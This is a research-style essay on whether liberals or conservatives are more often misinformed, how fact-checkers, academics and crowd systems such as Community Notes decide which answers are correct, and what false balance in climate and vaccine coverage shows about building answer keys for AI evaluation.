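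Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments of this kind, with 18,815 American participants. They expressed bias as a correlation, where 0 means the political direction of the information made no difference. The average was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. Comparing the two groups within each experiment gave a difference of 0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.020 to 0.038. This is good evidence that liberals and conservatives had very similar average bias in this kind of test.

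Individual experiments varied widely, though. In one on health care, the bias was 0.449 for conservatives and 0.106 for liberals. In another, on several social policies, it was 0.536 for liberals, while conservatives showed none. Ditto and colleagues couldn't identify what caused the variation. A researcher could therefore make either side look more biased by choosing the right topic for an experiment.

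The conclusion faces two serious objections. The first is that what looks like bias may be reasonable. A person who has read a lot of good research on the death penalty has reason to doubt a study that contradicts it. Ditto and colleagues accept that this is hard to rule out, and tried to limit the problem by including only experiments in which people judged the information itself and not just the issue. The second objection is that these experiments may not resemble real political disputes. Defenders of the view that conservatives are more biased have called for tests that use claims people are currently arguing about. Critics such as the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost reject the idea that the two sides are equally biased.

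Tests with real news have produced mixed results. Clemm von Hohenberg found more bias among liberals, while Rathje and colleagues found more among conservatives. Garrett and Bond say their data are consistent in some respects with greater conservative bias but don't establish it. Both sides clearly have a congruence bias, a tendency to believe news that favours their own side, but nobody has shown that one side's is reliably larger.

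A newer review, *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), helps to explain how this bias leads to errors. It combined 67 articles covering 194,438 people in 40 countries. In the 14 articles reporting experiments that varied whether the news suited the participant's politics, people were much more sceptical of unwelcome news, by 0.78 standard deviations, but they told true from false about equally well in both cases. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports the same pattern.

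Congruence bias causes about as many mistakes as it prevents when the set of claims is balanced, but not when it is lopsided.

### Do people know when they are wrong?

A person who suspects they might be wrong about a claim is easier to correct than one who is certain. Participants in the 2019 panel had also rated their confidence, and *The political (a)symmetry of metacognitive insight into detecting misinformation* (Geers, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) used those ratings to test whether people were more confident when they were right. The analysis adjusted for how much each group knew, so a group with many wrong answers could still score well if its members were unsure about them.

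Across all of the statements, both sides' confidence was a good guide to whether they were right, with scores close to the theoretical ideal. Republicans' and conservatives' confidence was a much poorer guide when the correct answer was politically unwelcome, meaning that the statement was either true and helped the other side or false and helped their own. Democrats and liberals had no comparable drop. Dolan (2024), in *Conservatives exhibit greater metacognitive inefficiency, study finds*, reports that the problem was most pronounced among people with extreme conservative views.

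In their supplement, Geers and colleagues describe 12 ways of running the analysis. The pattern appeared in 11 of them, so it is less likely to be a statistical fluke of one method. But all 12 used the same people and the same 240 statements, so they don't amount to a replication.

By contrast, *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* reports that Democrats were more accurate but that Republicans had slightly better insight into their own accuracy when the headlines were politically balanced. Three of the four researchers behind the 2024 study are now re-examining the question with a team at a new project. According to *Metacognition and political attitudes*, a project description from the German research institute IWM, the team expects to find overconfidence at both political extremes and no systematic difference between left and right. For now, the asymmetry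 in confidence is much less certain than the gap in accuracy.

### Do people believe the wrong answers they give?

A Republican who tells a pollster that Clinton sold uranium to Russia might believe it, or might just be expressing dislike of Clinton. If most such answers only express dislike, surveys overstate how misinformed people are.

Researchers can test this by paying for correct answers. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, with 3,364 participants in total, some people could earn up to a dollar for judging the headlines accurately. In the first experiment, payment raised the average score only from 10.43 to 11.01 out of 16, but it reduced partisan bias by 31%. Partisan bias was the number of welcome headlines a person called true minus the number of unwelcome ones they called true.

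Nearly all of the change came from true headlines that suited the other party. Payment raised the share of these that people accepted from 38% to 52%, but it had no significant effect on belief in false headlines. So people may be understating their belief in inconvenient truths, but they seem to believe the falsehoods they endorse, or at least a dollar isn't enough to change their answers.

Rathje and colleagues also report that payment closed 52% of the accuracy gap between conservatives and liberals, but that figure compares paid conservatives with unpaid liberals. Judging by the effect sizes in the paper, payment improved accuracy by about half a headline for liberals and 0.86 of a headline for conservatives. If both sides are paid, the gap shrinks by only about a fifth, from 1.67 headlines to roughly 1.3.

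The improvement may not come from sincerity. Fact-checkers decided which answers earned money, so paid participants might have answered as they thought the fact-checkers would. But simply reminding people that others value accuracy, and promising them feedback on their answers, also raised acceptance of unwelcome true headlines, from 35% to 44%. Paid participants also spent slightly longer on each headline, so some of them may just have thought harder.

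Lack of effort seems to be part of the problem. PsyPost's *How unexpected news angles help partisan readers spot misinformation* (2026) describes an experiment in which partisans read news stories containing false claims. When a story had the slant they expected from that outlet, they put in little effort, missed the false claims and largely agreed with the text. They were better at spotting the false claims when the slant surprised them.

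In several earlier experiments, payment reduced partisan differences, but in one it increased belief in false stories. Surveys probably overstate partisan disagreement about facts somewhat, but most of the disagreement is probably real.

### Topics on which the left is more often wrong

The average gap doesn't hold on every topic. Almost a quarter of the viral falsehoods in the 2019 panel helped the left, and some surveys have found large errors that are more common among liberals.

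In 2021 the Skeptic Research Center published a survey in which Americans estimated how many unarmed Black men the police had killed in 2019. The available databases suggested a few dozen at most. More than half of those who described themselves as very liberal guessed 1,000 or more, but far fewer conservatives did. In 2020 Gallup and the investment firm Franklin Templeton asked what share of people infected with the coronavirus needed to go to hospital. The correct answer at the time was between 1% and 5%, but 41% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans said it was at least half.

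Liberals can also be worse at judging what people believe. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, participants estimated how much typical liberals and conservatives care about different moral concerns. Everyone knew roughly how the two groups differ, but most exaggerated the difference. Liberals were the least accurate, and exaggerated even the views of other liberals.

Like the older polls about Iraq and Obama, these surveys are limited by the researchers' choice of questions. They show that the left makes serious factual errors, but they don't show that it makes as many as the right. The pandemic shows how much the choice of question matters. Democrats were more likely to overestimate the risk of hospitalization, while Americans who trusted conservative news outlets tended to underestimate the danger and hold more false beliefs about the virus.

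### Evidence from outside the United States

There is less evidence from other countries. *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* found that people who trusted liberal outlets had fewer misperceptions about the virus in all three countries. People who trusted conservative outlets had more misperceptions in the United States and Canada, but not in the United Kingdom. Differences between the countries' conservative media might explain that exception better than a general tendency of conservatives to believe falsehoods.

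The media may also help explain the American results in the same study. Conservatism no longer significantly predicted misperceptions once the analysis included which outlets people trusted, and trust in conservative outlets was a strong predictor. This doesn't prove that the outlets caused the errors, since people who already held those beliefs may have sought out media that agreed with them.

*Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family*, a study of misinformation in Hungary, says that research in the United States and Western Europe mostly finds conservative voters easier to deceive. Its authors expected the same of supporters of Hungary's conservative government. But they describe the country as an informational autocracy, where the government keeps power largely by controlling information. In such a system, supporters of any ruling party, left or right, might be more misinformed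 because most of the falsehoods they meet would favour their side.

The meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay covers more countries, but only 6% of its participants were in Asia and 2% in Africa, so it does not show that the right is less accurate everywhere.

### What the three gaps imply for an AI model

Differences between partisans in the claims they encounter, in how well they judge those claims, and in how biased they are towards their own side are separate findings, and the evidence is stronger for the first two. In both large American samples, from 2019 and from 2019–20, false claims favoured the right more than true claims did. There is also good evidence that liberals in the United States are better at telling true claims from false ones, although the size of their advantage depends on the test. There is no good evidence that either side is consistently more biased towards believing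 claims that suit it.

Confusing them could lead a developer to build a slanted model. In the 2019 panel, about 82% of the statements that helped the right were false, compared with 26% of those that helped the left. A model trained on such a set could learn to doubt a claim because it helps the right. But Garrett and Bond chose equal numbers of true and false statements. If 90% of political claims were true, and true and false claims each favoured the right as often as they did in the panel, only about a third of the claims that help the right would be false. A model that still treated them as 82% likely to be false would reject many true ones. It would have acquired a congruence bias even though every label in its training data was correct.

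## Who decides which answer is correct?

Most of the studies that found American conservatives less accurate relied on fact-checkers, journalists or academics to decide which claims were true. These groups lean left in the United States. In a 2022 survey of US journalists, 36% identified as Democrats and 3.4% as Republicans, and surveys of American academics also find far more Democrats than Republicans. A conservative can therefore object that "correct" only means accepted by institutions that favour the other side. If so, a model that learns to agree with those institutions will share their bias, and an evaluator who grades the model against their judgments won't detect it.

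The answers treated as correct can favour one political side even if nobody lies. Fact-checkers choose which speeches to check, editors choose whether to rate a claim "half true" or "mostly false", and economists choose which years of data to include. Each decision may be defensible, but if most of the people making them share a political outlook, their small errors could add up instead of cancelling out. Fact-checkers also quote academics, journalists quote fact-checkers, and AI developers train and test models on text from all of them, so several sources that agree may all be repeating one mistake.

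Opinions about fact-checkers follow party lines. In *Heroes or hacks*, Adair and Iannucci (2017) reviewed nearly 800 references to fact-checking and found that liberal writers admired it while conservative writers called it biased. These reactions are weak evidence of whether the verdicts are slanted, which has to be judged from the fact-checks themselves.

### Which claims fact-checkers choose

Suppose politicians from each party make 100 false statements in a year. Fact-checkers examine 40 of Party A's and 20 of Party B's, and correctly call all 60 false. Anyone who counts the verdicts will conclude that Party A makes twice as many false statements.

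Fact-checkers have plenty of room to choose which statements they check. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared the Washington Post's Fact Checker with PolitiFact and found that both had checked only one in ten statements. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared 11,639 Snopes articles with PolitiFact's and found matches for 749 of them, or 6.4%. The overlap was much larger for President Trump, because the Post tried to check everything he said. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found that of 513 Trump statements PolitiFact rated half true or worse, 77.4% were also in the Post's database.

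It is harder to tell whether the choices favour a party. In 2011 the political scientist Eric Ostermeier found that PolitiFact had rated about as many statements by Republicans as by Democrats, but that Republicans had made roughly three quarters of the statements it rated false or worse. Republicans may have said more false things, or PolitiFact may have picked out their weaker statements, and the count fits both explanations.

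A much larger study has the same problem. In *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) collected 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes had checked since 2008. The odds of mentioning a Democrat were 88.1% higher for false statements than for true ones, and the odds of mentioning a Republican were 26.5% lower. Many false statements that mention a Democrat are attacks on one, so these figures don't show that fact-checkers were hard on Democrats. When Chuai and colleagues took hostile language into account, the false statements were on average more pro-Republican. But nobody has a list of the statements that fact-checkers passed over, so the pattern could come from what people said or from what fact-checkers chose to check.

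Fact-checkers also seldom confirm claims. Only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's end in "true" or "mostly true". *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined posts that X users had asked Grok to verify in early 2026. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of them and judged 51.4% of those to be true. Grok is not an authoritative source, but a second AI system, Perplexity, agreed with about four fifths of a sample of its verdicts. So the claims people doubt are probably true far more often than published fact-checks suggest. A model could score well on a quiz made from fact-checks by calling every claim false, and the quiz may leave out true claims that one side makes and the other doubts.

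### How fact-checkers word their verdicts

Few political statements are simply true or false, so fact-checkers grade them. PolitiFact has six grades, from "true" to "pants on fire", and The Washington Post usually gives false or misleading claims one to four Pinocchios, with four the worst. Markowitz and colleagues compared the two sets of grades for Trump's statements and found a correlation of only 0.45. For the statements that PolitiFact called half true, the number of Pinocchios looked close to random. Trump once said he had won awards for environmental protection. The Post gave him four Pinocchios, but PolitiFact called the claim half true because he had received an award for donating land after failing to build a golf course on it.

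Most disagreements were by a single grade. But a fact-checker who usually gave one party the benefit of the doubt would produce differences of about this size, and few readers could detect the bias. Researchers make another judgement when they reduce the grades to "true" and "false" for an answer key. Chuai and colleagues counted "half true" as false. Their overall results were the same when they left out the mixed verdicts, but the conversion could decide whether a model's answer to an individual question was marked right or wrong.

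Some direct evidence suggests that the wording leans left, but it is weak. *FACTors* (2025) describes a test in which a language model trained to detect political bias classified many fact-checking organizations based on their reports, and rated more of them as leaning left than right. But such a model classifies language, so it may label an article correcting a false rumour about immigrants as left-wing even if every word is accurate. *FACTors* itself calls the scores "not decisive".

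### What researchers' choices do to the results

Many fact-checks rely on academic research, and researchers also have politics. In two experiments, reviewers read studies that were identical except for their conclusions. Left-leaning psychologists rated a manuscript higher when it found that student activists had better well-being than other students. Norwegian researchers thought a study was better designed when its conclusion suited the left. In *Who said or what said*, Javdani and Chang (2023) showed economists statements with randomly assigned sources. The economists agreed less when the source was outside the mainstream, although 82% of them said only the content should matter. That bias doesn't obviously help the left, since many economists outside the mainstream are to the left of it.

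These experiments are about how researchers judge finished work. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, asked whether politics also influences the results researchers produce. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 158 researchers, in 71 teams, used the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers had said whether they wanted immigration laws to be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau classified 31 teams as pro-immigration and nine as anti-immigration.

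The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Among the pro-immigration teams' estimates, 5.9% were positive and statistically significant and 2.8% were negative and significant. For the anti-immigration teams, the figures were 3.7% and 11.9%. The two groups' average estimates were close until Borjas and Breznau adjusted for factors such as the researchers' disciplines and statistical skills. After that, the gap between the groups was about as large as the distance from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates.

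They traced about two thirds of this gap to combinations of five decisions. One was whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country or by the number arriving each year. Others concerned which countries and survey years to include. None of these decisions is obviously wrong. But when other participants reviewed the research designs without knowing whose they were, they rated the moderate teams' designs highest and the pro-immigration teams' lowest.

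Commentators worried about left-wing dominance of universities quickly began citing the paper. Education Next's *Do Campus Monocultures Create Groupthink?* used it to argue that the problem extends to quantitative research, and *Scientists Are People* (Selterman, 2026) cited it to support the case for viewpoint diversity.

The finding is now in serious doubt. According to Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, it depends on a coding error. The categories for academic discipline were so narrow that four teams were each the only team in their category. Adjusting for a category with only one team absorbs that team's result, so the team contributes nothing to the estimated effect of ideology. The four teams' results went against the hypothesis, and the effect was no longer significant once Auspurg and Brüderl restored them.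 Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports that Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect only in the original and two close variants.

In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) deny that there was any coding error and stand by their conclusions. They ran 883 variations of their own in their original paper, and ideology had a significant effect, by a fairly lenient standard, in 88% of them. So two pairs of researchers have analysed the same data, each checked dozens or hundreds of alternatives, and reached opposite conclusions.

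An effect that depends on how the analyst groups academic disciplines isn't good evidence of ideological bias, especially with only nine anti-immigration teams. Borjas and Breznau called their analysis exploratory. But nobody disputes that competent teams got very different answers from identical data. An answer key based on any one team's result would have been unreliable, whatever that team's politics.

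### The laboratory-leak hypothesis

The origin of COVID-19 is probably the best-known politically charged question that experts and fact-checkers declared settled too soon. The first known outbreak was in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a major coronavirus laboratory. In February 2020 the Republican senator Tom Cotton suggested that the virus might have come from the laboratory, and President Trump later said the same. People were making at least three different claims: that the virus was a bioweapon, that scientists had engineered it, and that a natural virus had escaped by accident. There was much less evidence against an accident than against a bioweapon, but critics often dismissed all three claims together.

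That February, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning the idea of an unnatural origin as a conspiracy theory. The statement didn't disclose that its organizer, Peter Daszak, ran a group that had funded research at the Wuhan laboratory. In March, five scientists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe any laboratory scenario was plausible. Private messages made public in 2023 showed that some of the five had taken the possibility more seriously than the paper implied.

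News outlets and Facebook followed the scientists. A Washington Post headline said that experts had already debunked Cotton's theory. PolitiFact gave its worst rating to a claim that the virus was man-made, and Facebook began removing posts repeating it. In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that an accidental release from a lab and a natural spillover both remained viable explanations. Within weeks, PolitiFact had withdrawn its verdict, Facebook had stopped the removals and the Post had corrected its headline.

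The origin of COVID-19 is still unresolved. The FBI, the Energy Department and the CIA came to favour a laboratory origin, the last two with low confidence, while other US intelligence agencies leaned towards a natural origin. Many virologists think the evidence points to a market in Wuhan. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization also leaned towards a natural origin, but said it couldn't rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the necessary data.

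The fact-checkers' mistake was therefore to mark an unresolved claim as false. They thought a natural origin was more likely, and that may turn out to be right. In 2020, the best available answer was that nobody knew yet, but a model that gave it would have been marked wrong under an answer key from that year.

The case supports the conservative objection in two ways. First, the hypothesis came mainly from Trump's side, and dislike of its supporters probably made it easier to dismiss, although scientists also had other motives, such as protecting their field. Second, the usual safeguard failed, because fact-checkers consulted experts, as they are supposed to, and the experts had overstated their case. But this is one example, famous because it went wrong, and we can't tell from it how often fact-checkers make such mistakes.

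### Do fact-checkers agree with each other?

Different fact-checking organizations rarely contradict each other, which is evidence that they don't make up their verdicts to suit their politics or their mood. Lee, Xiong and colleagues found that Snopes and PolitiFact gave identical ratings to 521 of the 749 claims they had both checked. The researchers read the other 228 cases by hand and found only one real contradiction. In 98 cases the two sites simply used different labels, and in 57 the claims weren't quite the same. In others the sites had focused on different details. For example, Snopes gave a rating of "false" to the claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise in 2022. PolitiFact agreed that salaries hadn't changed but chose "mostly false", because the budgets for members' offices had gone up.

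Markowitz and colleagues also report near-total agreement on whether Trump's statements were true, but their main comparison couldn't have found much disagreement. The Post's database contained only false and misleading statements, so if the Post had checked a statement and found it true, the researchers would have counted it as unchecked. A better test is the 64 statements that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true, only one of which was in the Post's database. A separate comparison with Snopes and FactCheck.org found no contradictions, though few statements overlapped.

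Other researchers have found much less agreement. Wack and Warren describe an earlier study in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts that X users had asked an AI model about. The fact-checkers agreed only 59.3% of the time. Agreement was probably lower because an organization can skip a claim that is too vague to settle, while the three fact-checkers had to rate every post they were given.

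Experts have the same difficulty. *NewsBench* (2026) reports that experts who verified claims in AI-written news had an agreement score of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of their disagreements were about how strict to be. For example, experts could accept the same evidence for the claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, but differ on whether it amounted to "most". The experts also made mistakes. Fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had marked true and an AI judge had marked false. In 60% of them, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous.

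Fact-checkers' verdicts are fairly reliable on the plain claims they choose to publish, and much less so on vague ones. But even perfect agreement wouldn't answer the conservative objection, because people who share a slant will agree. To test for a shared slant, researchers need judges with different politics.

### Ratings from politically balanced groups

After the 2020 election, Twitter suspended far more conservatives than liberals, which many conservatives took as proof of bias. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study of this gap that Mosleh and four co-authors published in *Nature*. They tracked 9,000 users who had posted election hashtags in October 2020, half for Trump and half for Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

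The researchers then looked at which news sites each group had linked to before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites: 20 mainstream, 20 hyper-partisan and 20 that published fake news. Because conservatives might distrust those ratings, the team also used ratings from ordinary Americans. To balance such ratings, Mosleh and Rand (2022), in *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, averaged the scores separately for people who preferred the Democrats and people who preferred the Republicans, then took the midpoint so that both groups counted equally.

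With either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites as the Biden group. The gap remained even when only Republicans rated the sites, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. Mosleh and his co-authors found similar patterns in seven other datasets, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

This is strong evidence against the idea that left-leaning fact-checkers invented the gap. But the researchers still chose the 60 sites, and people may rate a site lower just because they haven't heard of it. A site's reputation is also only a rough guide to the quality of any particular story on it. The study shows that a neutral rule against sharing low-quality news would have led to more suspensions of conservatives, so the difference in suspensions can't prove bias by itself. As the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't rule out bias by Twitter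 either.

### How X's Community Notes requires agreement

Community Notes is a system on X that judges individual posts without professional fact-checkers. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp win, so X uses what it calls a bridging algorithm. In its basic form, the algorithm predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

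$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating and $i_u$ is how generously the user tends to rate. The algorithm uses past ratings to place each user ($f_u$) and each note ($f_n$) on a scale of viewpoints, which in practice tends to resemble left and right. If a note appeals only to one side, the term $f_u f_n$ accounts for its good ratings. The term $i_n$ is the remaining approval, which viewpoint can't explain. X displays a note only if $i_n$ is high enough, which in effect requires people who usually disagree with each other to find the note helpful.

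Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used this system to decide which posts were misleading. They collected 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 and inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts they followed. Republicans had written 60% of the posts on which someone proposed a note. Of the 19,569 notes that passed the bridging test, 70% were on posts by Republicans, or 2.3 for every one on a post by a Democrat. The Republican share was highest on health, at 82%, and lowest on the economy, at 64%.

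Two innocent explanations for the gap don't fit the data well. Republicans didn't have more notes because they posted more, since Democrats were more active in a random sample of 474,394 posts. And the gap grew once notes needed support from both sides, whereas it should have shrunk if it came from an excess of Democratic volunteers.

The exact ratio is less certain. It was 1.7 or 2.1 with two other ways of inferring party. Volunteers also choose which posts to write about, and R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that the vast majority of their notes don't get enough ratings to receive a verdict. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* found the system less effective on polarizing topics, where agreement is hardest to get. Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes is struggling* describes a rumour that one update of a Los Angeles vote count had added no ballots for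 a candidate named Pratt. No note appeared, even though county records and a prosecutor aligned with Trump's movement both refuted the rumour. If one party's false claims go without a note more often, the true ratio could be higher or lower than 2.3.

The crowd isn't entirely independent of the professionals either, since a note can cite a fact-check. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) found that note writers and users who replied with links to fact-checks agreed on 80.2% of the posts both had covered, and agreed more often when a post was misleading than when it wasn't. X can't correct the lower agreement on posts that aren't misleading under its current rules, because it doesn't display notes confirming that a post is accurate.

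Both studies included many conservatives among their raters, and both still found the gap. Left-leaning fact-checkers therefore can't be the whole reason that American conservatives appear to share more misinformation. This doesn't show that any individual verdict was correct, and it is little help with disputed questions of cause and effect, which neither news-site ratings nor notes on posts are designed to settle.

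### Which answer keys are most exposed to slant?

Some answer keys leave much less room for politics than others. The ranking below is a judgement, because researchers have directly compared only a few of these keys.

| Answer key, from least to most exposed | Example | How slant can get in |
|---|---|---|
| Official counts and resolved events | Recorded homicides; who won an election | What the agency counts, and how |
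| Politically balanced panels judging plain claims | Whether a post is misleading | Which claims the panel sees |
| Several fact-checkers who agree on a plain claim | Whether Congress raised its own pay | Choice of claims; shared assumptions |
| Many studies that reach similar results | Immigration and local crime | Which questions researchers ask and which results journals publish |
| Experts' opinions before the evidence is in | The origin of COVID-19 in 2020 | Shared politics; conflicts of interest |
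| A few studies that conflict | Immigration and support for social programmes | Almost every choice in the analysis |

Fact-checkers follow a similar order. The National Press Foundation's *Fact-Checkers Search for Reality* recommends hard numbers first, then academic experts or non-partisan bodies such as the Congressional Budget Office. Official numbers can come under political pressure, though. President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. If a government starts to interfere with its statistics, they belong much lower in the table.

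An answer key can be well protected from partisan slant and still be wrong. A panel of ten Democrats and ten Republicans has no partisan majority, but its members may know nothing about criminology. The research that Marie and Pinotti reviewed is a much better guide on immigration and local crime. Looking things up can help. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) reports that the correlation between liberals' and conservatives' ratings of news items rose from 0.82 to about 0.9 when raters researched the items first, but barely changed on a second set of items.

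It also matters whether an academic finding suits the researchers' own politics. Academics who lean left have little political reason to find that rent control damages housing, so the DIW review of rent control is harder to dismiss as ideology than an equally good review whose results suit the left. An evaluator should check findings that the left likes against other kinds of evidence, such as official data or work by researchers with different politics, rather than reject them.

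The answer keys that are hardest to accuse of bias also cover the least of what parties argue about. Police records can establish that homicides fell in 2025, but Trump and his opponents mostly disagree about why. An evaluator who tests a model only on official counts will learn very little about how it handles questions about causes. One who includes those questions needs to accept "the evidence doesn't settle this" as a possible correct answer, and to record when each answer was checked.

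## What did journalism learn from giving two sides equal weight?

Journalists had to handle factual disputes without an agreed set of correct answers long before AI developers did. In the first half of the twentieth century, American and British news organisations adopted the practice of balance, quoting the main opposing sides and giving them roughly equal attention. This works well for many political arguments. But on other questions, such as whether humans are warming the climate, it led newspapers to present two positions as equally supported when the evidence clearly favoured one, an error known as false balance.

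### The case for balance

Many nineteenth-century American newspapers openly supported a party. A paper that wanted readers from every party had to treat the parties fairly, and reporters came to see fairness as part of their profession. Balance also protects newspapers, because an editor accused of favouring Republicans can point to a Democrat quoted in the same article.

Reporters also use balance when they can't tell who is right. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) cites earlier research that called balance "a surrogate for validity checks", because a typical journalist has neither the time nor the expertise to check a scientific claim.

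There is a good argument for balance. A reporter who has an hour to decide which party is right about a budget will sometimes choose wrongly, and will probably make more mistakes in favour of the party they prefer. Quoting both sides limits the damage. Balance is also easier to check than accuracy, because an editor can see that a story quotes both sides without knowing which is right. And on questions of value, such as how long prison sentences should be, readers are entitled to hear the arguments and decide for themselves.

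Giving two sides equal weight can even be more accurate than deferring to experts. In early 2020, a newspaper that gave equal space to the possibilities that COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident or from nature would have described the evidence better than one that called the laboratory accident theory debunked.

The main weakness of balance is that people can exploit it. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a plan, leaked in 1998, by a group that included large oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy organisations. The group proposed a $600,000 media budget and wanted to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views and train them in public relations. It would measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. If reporters always quote two sides, anyone losing an argument on the evidence can gain a lot by supplying a second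 side, and they gain most when the evidence is most lopsided.

### Climate coverage in American newspapers

Boykoff and Boykoff searched four leading newspapers for news stories that mentioned "global warming" between 1988 and 2002: the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, the New York Times and the Los Angeles Times. They found 3,543, left out opinion pieces, and read a sample of 636. Of these, 340 discussed whether humans were contributing to the warming:

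| How the article treated the human contribution | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Gave only the case that it exists | 5.88% |
| Gave both sides but emphasised that it exists | 35.29% |
| Gave both sides roughly equal attention | 52.65% |
| Gave both sides but emphasised doubt | 6.18% |

They compared this coverage with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, and concluded that the newspapers were biased. They meant that an ordinary professional habit had distorted the coverage, not that reporters were pushing a political view.

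The 52.65% figure slightly overstates how badly the newspapers did, because the science changed over those 15 years. The IPCC said in its first report, in 1990, that the warming observed so far could be largely natural, and it did not report a discernible human influence until 1995. A story that gave natural causes equal attention in 1991 was much less wrong than the same story would have been in 2002, but the study coded them the same way. The trend still counts against the newspapers, because most stories in 1988 and 1989 emphasised the human contribution, and reporters moved to equal treatment from 1990, as the evidence was getting stronger.

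Another result is much weaker. Of 367 articles on how to respond to warming, 78.20% gave roughly equal attention to options ranging from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory. Boykoff and Boykoff called this deficient too, arguing that scientists agreed on the need for immediate and mandatory action. The Inkstain blog post *Boykoff revisited* (2008) objected that this criticism confuses scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. The objection is right. Whether governments should force companies to cut emissions depends partly on who should bear the cost, and climate scientists have no special authority on that, so it was reasonable for journalists to balance the options.

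The study also analysed only articles, so it can't show that the coverage misled readers. An earlier post, Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), cited surveys in which the American public already accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate.

Reporters later changed their approach. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) coded 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 2,662 that took a position on what causes climate change, 90% reflected the scientific consensus, about 6% gave false balance and about 4% denied or played down the human role. The accurate share was lowest in 2010, at 82%, after hackers had published climate scientists' emails, and highest in 2015, at 96%.

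The drop from 53% to 6% exaggerates the improvement, because the two studies measured different things. The later one covered more countries, included letters and editorials, and left out the Wall Street Journal and the Los Angeles Times. It also counted articles as accurate if they took human-caused warming for granted, as a New York Times story about a bill to cut emissions did. But both studies included the New York Times and the Washington Post, and the later one found false balance in only 6.9% of the Times's articles and 3.9% of the Post's. The change of method alone is unlikely to explain numbers that low.

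By then, the least accurate newspapers were often presenting only the wrong side, which a rule against false balance does not prevent. At Canada's conservative National Post, 20% of articles denied or minimised the human role in climate change, while 9% gave the two sides equal treatment.

### How two opposing experts mislead readers

Experiments are better evidence of how balance affects an audience. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) gave Americans one of four statements about economics and a table showing how a panel of leading economists had voted on it. Nearly all the economists agreed on two of the statements. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. They were split on the other two, including whether a higher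 federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% agreed and 36% disagreed).

Some participants saw only the table, while others also read one short comment from an economist on each side. Although everyone could see the real numbers, participants who read the comments perceived noticeably less agreement among the panel, mainly on the statements with near-unanimous support. They were also less likely to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy.

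The effect was modest. In three similar experiments with film reviews, adding the best and worst review made people worse at separating acclaimed films from mediocre ones, by between 0.29 and 0.59 standard deviations. The effect was largest when participants had to rate, and therefore read, each review. Opposing quotations can hide a consensus, but the film experiments also showed that similar ones can exaggerate it. People who read two typical reviews perceived more agreement among the critics than those who saw only the numbers.

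Koehler deliberately chose subjects that few people feel strongly about. Two experiments on vaccines came closer to a real controversy. In 1998 the British physician Andrew Wakefield suggested in *The Lancet* that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might be linked to autism. Other researchers discredited the idea, but reporters kept presenting it as one side of a debate, which helped keep it alive, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Sticking with the truth* (2013).

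*The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013) describes an experiment with 320 undergraduates. Each read an article that gave claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, only claims for it, only claims against it, or something unrelated to health. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines are safe and less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) repeated the design with 327 people to study why. Readers of the balanced article were more likely to think that medical experts were divided, and this belief explained why they were less certain.

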